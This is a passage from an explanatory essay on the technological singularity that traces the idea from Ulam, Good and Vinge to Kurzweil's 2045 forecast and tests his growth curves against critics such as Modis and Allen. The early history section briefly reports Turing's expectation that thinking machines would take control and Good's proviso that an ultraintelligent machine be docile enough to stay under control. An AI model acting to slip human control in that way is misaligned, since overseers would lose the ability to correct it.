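# The technological singularity and the merging of humans with machines: Kurzweil's proposal and its critics

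## What is meant by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technical change becomes too fast and too deep for unaided humans to follow. Many writers expect it to result from *recursive self-improvement*, in which improvements to artificial intelligence (AI) raise its ability to improve AI further. Others expect it to result from the continuation of a long historical acceleration. The best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, who predicts the singularity for 2045 and argues that humans will remain part of it by merging with their machines. His critics dispute the date and the growth curves he uses to support it. They also doubt that the technology for merging will exist in time, and some think that the merged being would not be conscious, would not be the same person, or would no longer be human.

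A few terms recur in the debate. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers differ on exactly what qualifies, so a forecast of AGI means little without its definition. A *superintelligence* is an intellect far above the best humans in nearly every field. A *brain-computer interface* (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. *Uploading* means copying or moving the functional organisation of a brain (roughly, how its parts affect one another) to a computer. *Merger*, the loosest of these terms, covers any joining of a human mind with machine intelligence so that both work as one system, whether through an interface, artificial parts that replace pieces of the brain, or uploading.

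### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and computing and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

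Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence from a long memoir. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not say which of the two men used the word "singularity". The sentence does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose all interest in science. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) attributes the sentence to von Neumann himself and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, though "ever accelerating" would fit many other curves equally well.

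Seven years after Ulam's memoir, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Kurzweil omits when he quotes the passage.

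Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea past Good to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good himself had outlined the intelligence explosion in 1959. In 1965 he predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen, but his guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks much better today. He declined to guess how later machines would work, reasoning that ultraintelligent machines would be designing them.

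Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made that last remark his main point and gave it the name. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first in print on the subject. In the passage, which the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* reproduces in its entry *Singularity*, he wrote that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The problem was partly professional, because a novelist who wanted to set a story among the stars could no longer extrapolate that far if an intelligence greater than the novelist's would appear first.

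The fuller statement is an essay that he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gives four routes by which technology might produce a greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as one superhuman entity;
- interfaces between computers and humans so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
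- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware. Because hardware had progressed steadily, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge called the network and interface routes *intelligence amplification* and thought they were very likely easier than pure AI. He reasoned that humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems, so extending human abilities should be easier than understanding what humans are and then reproducing all of it in machines. Merging had therefore appeared in the literature, as one of several routes, twelve years before Kurzweil's 2005 book. Vinge hoped that it would also be safer, but admitted that he could not show this. Amplifying a few individuals might create a sinister elite, and amplified humans would retain a rivalry that evolved over millions of years and that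 a mind built from scratch might lack.

Vinge also described what would happen if the prediction failed. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might fall short of a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Engineers would then become unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would level off, and people would have very powerful computers that never woke up. He thought this would probably seem a golden age but would also be an end of progress. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity; without it there would only be an excess of technical wealth. He therefore thought Ulam's sentence, which he read as a remark about normal progress, was not quite about the singularity.

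### Kurzweil's definition

Kurzweil came to the subject through his work as an inventor. He discovered computers in 1960, at the age of twelve, and later that decade wrote a program that matched high-school students to colleges. In the 1970s he decided that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and he began to model technological trends so that he could design for the components and markets that would exist when a product was ready. This modelling led to his long-range forecasts, which he published in 1999 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in 2005 in *The Singularity Is Near* and in 2024 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In 2012 he joined Google to work on machine learning and language.

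Kurzweil opens his 2005 book with a broad definition of the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition does not mention machine intelligence, but two pages later he calls the singularity the "culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology". He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with its own way of storing and processing information: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch and results from the merger.

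By 2024, Kurzweil had made the merger of humans with machines central to his definition of the singularity. In a passage of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quoted by Daniel S. Smith on the Times of Israel's blog site, he describes a 2045 in which our minds leave the skull, run on a material millions of times faster than biological tissue and expand our intelligence "millions-fold". He calls this "the core of my definition of the Singularity". In a passage quoted in the *Publishers Weekly* review, he expects brain-computer interfaces to make this possible by extending the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain, which does much of our abstract thinking) with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. A review for the Cato Institute identifies a slightly different core, the access humans would gain to their own "source code", which would let a "super AI" redesign both itself and us.

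According to Penguin's summary of *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and humans will be able to connect their brains directly with it by 2045. In the summary, "the Singularity" refers only to this connection. Vinge would have dated the Singularity to the 2030s, when the first superhuman mind appears on this timeline.

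Suppose AI surpasses every human mind and nobody ever merges with it. Vinge's singularity has then happened, and perhaps Good's intelligence explosion too, but not the singularity as Kurzweil defined it in 2024. In Vinge's sense, "humans will take part in the singularity" is a prediction, and quite possibly a false one. In Kurzweil's later sense, the statement is nearly true by definition, and the open question is whether such a singularity will happen at all. Neither definition settles whether humans could keep up with AI.

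The ambiguity also affects current claims about the singularity. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity. That claim could be defended on some definitions, but it is false on Kurzweil's 2024 definition because no one has yet extended a human neocortex into the cloud.

### Three claims under one name

By the mid-2000s, people were using "singularity" for several theses at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had argued for years that self-improving AI was possible and dangerous, tried to separate them. His *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) distinguishes three schools and gives each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

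He places Kurzweil in the *accelerating change* school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

Vinge represents the *event horizon* view, named after the boundary of a black hole, from beyond which no light reaches an outside observer. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and the core claim is that a future shaped by better minds will differ from ours in kind. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

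Good and Yudkowsky describe the singularity as an *intelligence explosion*. Technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with better brain interfaces, for example, would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

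Each of these can hold without the other two. Progress could keep speeding up for two centuries because the world has more researchers with better tools, even if no mind ever becomes cleverer than today's cleverest humans. Change would then accelerate, perhaps along a curve that anyone can extrapolate, without an explosion or a horizon. Technology could also advance at a constant rate until one laboratory happens to build a machine that can redesign itself. Good's argument requires only that machine and does not depend on the price history of computers. An explosion need not create a horizon either, since humans might foresee the outcome in outline, for instance that the growth will stop at some physical limit. Finally, a single superior mind could create a horizon without an explosion if it found its own design too hard to improve, because we would still be unable to say what it would do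 next.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The forecaster tries to outguess a superhuman mind, which is impossible under the strong horizon claim. He also assumes that the old rate of progress persists after minds that run at the speed of transistors have taken over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

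This is recognisably Kurzweil's method, and he has a partial answer. His 2005 book includes Good's loop, in which machines gain access to their own designs and revise them in a cycle that unaided humans cannot follow. But he holds that the formula for accelerating progress predicts this loop. Human researchers would at some point become too slow to keep the acceleration going, and the shift to nonbiological intelligence lets it continue. The position is consistent, but it requires the further assumption that self-improving machines will speed up research by roughly the amount needed to stay on the old curve, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect that.

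Kurzweil disagrees with the strong claim that we cannot see past the singularity's horizon. He finds it difficult, "although not impossible", to look past it, and he thinks humans have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about what lies beyond. I think his view is better supported than the strong claim.

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. Yet a spectator who cannot predict any of its moves can still expect it to win. In a similar reply to Vinge, a contributor to *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argues that simpler creatures survive among humans with crude models of the few parts of our behaviour that concern them. Humans might likewise predict some behaviour of *posthumans*, beings descended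 or made from humans but with capacities far outside the human range, without understanding their thoughts.

Vinge's statements fit more than one school. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", which is the strongest form of the horizon view. But his 1993 essay also describes the essence of the singularity as an "intellectual runaway", which is Good's idea.

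### Why an exponential is not a mathematical singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, however long it continues, as a comparison of two simple equations shows.

Let x stand for the level of some technology, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, and let t be the time in years. Growth is exponential when the yearly gain is proportional to the level already reached:

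dx/dt = kx, with the solution x = x0·e^(kt).

Here x0 is the starting level and k the growth rate. For any date one cares to name, the formula gives a finite number. Now let the gain be proportional to the square of the level:

dx/dt = kx².

Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x0 − 1/x = kt, and therefore

x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t).

The denominator shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0), where x has no finite value. This is *hyperbolic* growth, and it has a true singularity at a definite date.

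With k = 0.05 a year and x0 = 1, both curves start out growing at 5 per cent a year and are hard to tell apart for a while.

| Year | Exponential (dx/dt = kx) | Hyperbolic (dx/dt = kx²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The doubling times explain the difference. The exponential curve doubles every 13.9 years. The hyperbolic curve takes ten years over its first doubling, five over the second and two and a half over the third, and since 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The square reflects stronger feedback, in which a better technology raises the percentage rate of growth as well as the absolute gain. No real technology reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic trend must break down by the date at which it would become infinite.

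Kurzweil's curves are exponential, so they stay finite at every date. The same is true of the "double" exponential growth he claims, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He concedes that mathematically there is no discontinuity or rupture, and that the growth rates remain finite, although extraordinarily large. Instead of a singular point, he offers the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But an exponential has no knee. Moving along it by any number of years has the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis, so where the curve appears to bend depends on where the chart ends. In the same remarks of July 2026, Altman spoke of one exponential without a single decisive tipping point, which is an odd way to describe a singularity, though it fits an exponential.

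The rupture in Kurzweil's account is therefore relative to an observer. He writes that change will *appear* to tear the fabric of history from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one calendar year would be like a millennium. A person whose own thinking had sped up with the machines would see rapid but continuous progress where everyone else saw a rupture. Because no point on an exponential curve differs in kind from any other, the year 2045 has to come from comparing estimates of machine and human capacity rather than from the shape of the curve.

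## Why does Kurzweil expect progress to accelerate?

Kurzweil bases his estimate of future machine capacity on a trend he calls the *law of accelerating returns*, in which information technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of a technology to build the next. His standard example is computers. Engineers drew the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but engineers now design chips on computers that fill in many of the details, so a better computer shortens the work on the next one.

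In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) adds a second feedback loop. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate should itself rise. He thinks the law holds for any evolutionary process, including biological evolution, and he regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution by other means.

Kurzweil argues that most people miss the acceleration because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He recalls a panel where a Nobel laureate dismissed worries about self-replicating nanoscale machines because nobody would see them for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was about right at the current rate of progress, but that the rate doubles every decade, so the same progress would take only twenty-five years.

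Kurzweil's estimate is a little high. If the rate of progress rises smoothly and doubles every ten years, twenty-five calendar years contain 67 years of progress at the starting rate, and a full hundred take about thirty. His figure results if each decade's final rate is applied to the whole decade (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). The same shortcut yields his claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress, whereas smooth doubling gives about 15,000. His general point still holds. But nobody can measure "a year of progress", and Kurzweil relies mostly on something measurable, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys.

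### From S-curves to an exponential

No single method of computing improves exponentially forever. In *celebrating*, a collection of his older essays, Kurzweil (2020) says that a method usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limit. He calls each method a *paradigm*. When the gains begin to shrink, investors put money into alternatives, and by the time the old method reaches its limit, its successor usually already has a niche market. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors were well established in portable radios.

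Kurzweil counts five paradigms of computing so far. Electromechanical calculators processed the 1890 US census. Codebreakers used relay machines in the Second World War, and the broadcaster CBS used a vacuum-tube computer to predict Eisenhower's election. The first space launches used transistor machines. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, are the fifth paradigm and the only one that Moore's law describes.

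To compare machines across paradigms, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

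Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to take over as the sixth paradigm. Chips are nearly flat, whereas the brain is three-dimensional and has about a hundred trillion connections between neurons working at once. Each connection performs only about 200 calculations a second, some ten million times slower than an electronic circuit. Three-dimensional circuits would combine the brain's parallelism with electronic speed. In 2001 he suggested carbon nanotubes as a possible material and estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

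A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new paradigm arrives on time and brings as much improvement as the last. If each paradigm multiplies computing power per dollar by a thousand over twenty years, three paradigms give a billionfold gain in sixty years, an average of one doubling every two years. If the third paradigm arrives twenty years late, or yields a factor of ten instead of a thousand, growth falls below that rate. Kurzweil's account of investment explains why people look for a successor when the old method falters, but it does not guarantee that they will find one in time or that it will have as much room for improvement. He infers both from the four transitions that have already happened.

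Critics often compare such trends to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until food and space run out. Kurzweil answers that technology draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources, the design knowledge that each generation of tools adds to and the variety of human ideas and market conditions from which innovators choose. He accepts that there is a physical ceiling, because a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation. Kurzweil (2005), in *Epilogue*, puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second and does not expect computing to approach its physical limits this century.

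### The six epochs

Kurzweil treats the history of computing as part of a much longer acceleration, which he divides into the six epochs. *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives rough intervals for the early ones. The first self-replicating molecules on Earth (epoch two, biology) appeared about ten billion years after the first atoms (epoch one, physics and chemistry). Multicellular life took another 2.9 billion years. Animals walked on land 500 million years later, and the first mammals appeared 200 million years after that.

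These intervals shrink steadily, but the ones he gives for the third epoch, brains, do not. More than 100 million years passed between the first nerve nets and the first centralised brain, then 350 to 400 million before the first neocortex, and about 200 million more before the modern human brain. So how smooth the acceleration looks depends partly on the choice of milestones.

The fourth epoch, technology, covers tools, from papyrus to hard drives, that let people store and manipulate information outside their heads. The fifth, the merger of humans with machines, begins when a machine first passes a demanding Turing test, in which judges who converse by text cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil expects this by 2029. He expects people to connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s, and by then the nonbiological part of their minds would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological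 part. In the sixth epoch, intelligence would turn ordinary matter into the densest possible computing material.

The fifth epoch matters so much to Kurzweil because the fourth moves much faster than the third. Evolution enlarged our ancestors' brains by about one cubic inch every 100,000 years, while computing power per dollar, by his 2024 figure, doubles about every sixteen months. A mind that ran partly on computers could grow at the faster rate. The epochs place the merger in a history, but his calculation of the 2045 date doesn't depend on them.

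### The equations

Kurzweil (2005) expresses the law mathematically in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book. He makes two statements about three variables: V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time.

V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

The first makes computing power proportional to knowledge, and the second makes the growth of knowledge proportional to computing power. The constants c1 and c2 fix the proportions. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

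dW/dt = c1·c2·W, with the solution W = W0·e^(c1·c2·t).

Knowledge grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it. For example, if their growth rate c1·c2 were 0.35 a year, both would double about every two years.

Kurzweil then adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and lets them grow exponentially too:

N = c3·e^(c4·t)

dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t)·W

W = W0·exp[(c1·c2·c3/c4)·e^(c4·t)]

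The growth rate of W now rises in proportion to spending, so if spending doubles every ten years, the doubling time of W halves every ten years. Kurzweil sees this double exponential growth in the upward bend of his chart.

Some of this rests on data. Kurzweil gathered figures on computing power per dollar, including the shortening of its doubling time, and spending on computers has certainly grown. The two proportionalities, however, are assumptions. Kurzweil defends the first as conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit design and a faster algorithm each double V, an engineer who adopts both quadruples it. He offers little argument for the second, which ties the discovery of new knowledge to the power of existing computers alone and ignores the number of researchers and the difficulty of the remaining problems.

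A more general equation makes clear how much depends on the second assumption:

dW/dt = W^a

Growth is exponential only when a is exactly 1. If a is larger, growth is hyperbolic and W becomes infinite. If a is smaller because each advance makes the next one harder to find, growth is slower than exponential. At a = 1/2, for example, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time. Kurzweil considers values above 1 but rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He does not discuss values below 1. He needs the historical data to rule them out, so the equations describe the trend but give no independent reason to expect it to continue.

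The model also doesn't closely match Kurzweil's own data. It makes the doubling time inversely proportional to spending, so a fall in the doubling time from three years to one would imply that spending on computing only tripled over the century. Spending must have grown by far more than that.

### How he arrives at 2045

For the forecast itself Kurzweil uses a curve that he matched to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

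log10 S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

It gives 10^−5 for 1900, about 10^9.4 for 2000 and 10^16 for 2023.

To compare it with human brains, Kurzweil estimates how many calculations a brain performs. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^3 connections. In 2001 he assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, which gives 2 × 10^16 for the whole brain. In his 2005 book he rounds this to 10^16 and treats it as the computing power needed to reproduce what each region of the brain does. A simulation that followed the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would need about 10^19. He rounds the human population to ten billion, so on the lower figure all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations a second.

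The research project AI Impacts has reconstructed the rest of the derivation from the book. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it runs as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world by then spends $10^12 a year on computing, which is 10^9 purchases of $1,000 each. One year's purchases therefore add 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains.
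3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. The same spending adds 10^35 in a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil gives 2045 as the date of "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and cites the factor of a billion. He thinks the early 2030s would be too early for the singularity because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough.

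Kurzweil never derives the billionfold factor. AI Impacts finds it unclear why machines that add the equivalent of all human brains every year would not profoundly disrupt society, and suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound on the date. Kurzweil has also changed what the number refers to. His 2005 calculation compares a year's output of machines with all human brains. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him as saying that humans will multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. His 2024 book describes the gain as "millions-fold", though the date is 2045 in all three sources.

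His own curve also reaches the threshold slightly late. For 2045 it gives about 10^24.4 calculations per second for $1,000, which would make that year's purchases some 24 million times as powerful as all human brains. According to the appendix, $1,000 will buy 10^26 only around 2049. The calculation also counts only the hardware people buy in one year, as AI Impacts points out, and not the hardware they already have. This matters little, because if the amount bought at least doubles every year, all earlier purchases together add up to no more than the current year's.

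The brain estimate is far less certain than the date suggests. In *Brain limits*, Merkle estimates that the retina performs about 10^10 simple additions a second. Because the brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, he puts the whole brain at 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. According to polymath07 (2024), a blogger who reviewed *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil now puts it at 10^14, which is the top of Merkle's range and a hundredth of Kurzweil's 2005 figure.

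Yet even large changes in the estimate move the forecast by only a few years, because the curve is so steep. The dates below come from applying the 2005 curve to three of Kurzweil's estimates, assuming ten billion people and $10^12 of spending a year in each case.

| Calculations per second for one brain | Source of the estimate | $1,000 buys one brain's capacity | One year's purchases equal a billion times all human brains |
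|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2024 book | 2017 | 2044 |
| 10^16 | 2005 book, function of each region | 2023 | 2049 |
| 10^19 | 2005 book, every neuron in detail | 2032 | 2055 |

If estimates of the brain's capacity differ by a factor of 100,000, the predicted date of the singularity shifts by only eleven years, because the curve shortens the doubling time to about eight months by 2045. With the steady sixteen-month doubling of the 2024 book, the same difference would shift the date by 22 years, and all the dates would be later. The forecast therefore depends much more on the future growth rate than on anything neuroscientists might discover about the brain's capacity.

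### From hardware to software

The argument so far concerns only operations per second. Kurzweil agrees that human-level intelligence requires more than hardware with the capacity of a brain. Without the right software, he writes, "you just have an extremely fast calculator". His explanation of where that software would come from has changed since 2005.

At that time he expected researchers to copy it from the brain. They could slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every neuron and connection, or scan living brains at ever finer resolution. In 2001 he predicted that by 2030 they could send billions of nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, through the capillaries to scan the brain from inside. He held that the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases both double about every year, and that working models follow soon after the data. In Fortune's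 *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he predicted a functioning artificial brain in 2029, because hardware and software were both progressing exponentially. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he gives the same year for finishing the reverse engineering.

Kurzweil cites the human genome project as a precedent. Early critics calculated that at the existing speed the work would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. He also uses the genome to argue that the brain is simple enough to understand. The genome contains about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition (one sequence occurs about 300,000 times), and he estimates that it could be compressed to 23 million bytes, which is smaller than Microsoft Word. A mature brain holds perhaps a million times more information than that. Kurzweil says the difference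 comes from growth and learning, because the genome produces partly random wiring and experience then strengthens some connections and removes others.

Neither argument shows that the software would be ready when the hardware is. A sequencing project is complete when the last letter is in the database, but researchers with a complete brain map would still have to explain how the brain works. AI Impacts observes that Kurzweil never compares the growth of understanding with that of hardware or converts it into years. The genome's compressed size limits how much information the design contains, but it doesn't indicate how long people would need to work out what the design does. The 23 million bytes also don't describe the chemistry of living cells, through which the genome operates.

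By 2024 Kurzweil had a better argument, in which the software comes from training. *The Singularity Is Nearer* contrasts two approaches to AI that he learned about as a student in the 1960s. In the symbolic approach, programmers write down the rules an expert would follow. But rules interact, and even ten can combine in 1,023 ways, so beyond some point each correction causes more errors than it removes. In the connectionist approach, programmers build a network of simple units, show it examples, and adjust the strength of the connections until its answers improve. Nobody has to know the rules in advance, which Kurzweil considers one of the method's main advantages because it lets people solve problems they do not understand.

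Kurzweil illustrates the role of hardware with his 1964 visit to Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built an early neural network called the Perceptron. It had one layer and could recognise printed letters, but it failed when Kurzweil changed their size or font. Rosenblatt thought more layers would solve the problem, but he died in 1971 before he could test the idea. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that one-layer networks cannot solve certain kinds of problem, and most of the funding then disappeared. Between 1969 and 2016, computing power per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion. Networks with a hundred layers became practical, and adding layers began to work as Rosenblatt had expected.

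This ties software to hardware much more closely than brain scanning did. If cheaper computing lets people train larger networks, and larger networks find solutions that no programmer could write down, then better hardware leads to better software. But Kurzweil credits new algorithms and large collections of data as well as computing power, and neither necessarily advances as fast as hardware.

The newer argument also makes estimates of the brain's computing power less relevant. When Kurzweil expected AI to copy the brain's methods, the brain's calculations per second gave a rough measure of the computer required. A trained network doesn't copy those methods, so it may need more or less computing power than a brain to do the same task, and the power needed to train it must be estimated separately from the power needed to run it. Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, although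 his case no longer depends on reverse engineering the brain, which he had expected to produce it.

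## How well have Kurzweil's law and forecasts held up?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technology, was one of the first people to test Kurzweil's law. He had collected lists of the most important turning points in the history of the universe, and Kurzweil used them as data for a central chart in his 2005 book. The milestones on that chart get closer together towards the present. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) rejects the conclusion Kurzweil drew from them.

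### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth depends on what has already grown and also on the room that remains, which gives the *logistic* equation:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the size of whatever is growing, M is its ceiling and α is its initial growth rate. While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches M, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The result is an S-curve, which cannot be distinguished from an exponential using early data. By Modis's figures, the exponential is 15 per cent above the S-curve when X reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential may therefore have only a sevenfold increase left.

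His historical example is American oil. An exponential fits cumulative production well from 1859 to 1951, but after that cumulative production falls increasingly below the curve. He concludes from oil, Moore's law and world population that a trend grows at most fourteenfold after it begins to transform society.

Kurzweil usually answers that a new S-curve takes over when the old one flattens. Modis (2011) accepts that S-curves form chains but expects a period of slow growth between one and the next. He also thinks the whole chain follows a larger S-curve with its own ceiling.

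The mathematics is sound, but it can't be used to locate the ceiling, and Modis's estimates have been far too low. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within about ten years. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about two thirds of the whole world was online by 2022. Modis also thought that people would stop wanting more computing power, just as they had stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. Kurzweil was right that the ceiling was not close, although this doesn't show that his curve was right.

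The milestones are a weaker part of Kurzweil's case. Modis combined 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 milestones, and he acknowledges the defects in his data. He supplied the dates for one timeline himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment. When someone told him he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years. He suspects that part of the acceleration is an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

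Still, the data allow a rough test. Modis reasons that if milestones are equally important, each one brings an amount of change inversely proportional to the wait for the next. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these amounts. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022, while the logistic curve predicted the next one for 2033 and another for 2078. Some twenty years after his original study, Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones the exponential predicted by 2018 arrived.

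He made that judgment himself, and an admirer of deep learning might disagree. But infinite change did not occur. The failure counts against extrapolating the milestones, but much less against the law as Kurzweil applies it to computers. Modis's exponential rises with each *milestone*, which makes it hyperbolic in calendar time, unlike Kurzweil's curve for computers.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves questioned whether progress in hardware would lead to the software needed for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument premise by premise. In their argument, there are three ways to get this software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain in detail would require science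 to accelerate massively, and they saw reason to expect a slowdown instead.

They called this reason the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find among its neurons, so understanding it gets harder as we learn more. If so, better tools would speed up the research, but each discovery would add to the work that remains.

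In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the 2005 book. He argued that software improves too, citing a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He answered the complexity brake by repeating his argument that because the genome is small, the brain must reuse a limited number of designs many times.

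The planning problem shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips, but it is one well-defined problem and gives little evidence of how fast people were learning to build intelligence. The genome argument rules out a separate inherited blueprint for every circuit, but circuits could still vary as Allen and Greaves describe, since experience can make them differ even if they grow from the same design.

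Kurzweil's side of this exchange has held up better on AI, though not for the reasons he gave. Engineers took the third route and trained large networks from scratch, so they did not have to wait for neuroscientists to explain the brain. The complexity brake may still operate in neuroscience, where it would slow uploading and the more ambitious brain interfaces. The brake is therefore a more serious problem for Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and machines than for his forecast of human-level AI.

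### Ideas are getting harder to find

Allen and Greaves did not measure their brake, but economists later measured something similar across many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If each generation of tools made the next easier to create, a constant number of researchers should produce steady or rising growth.

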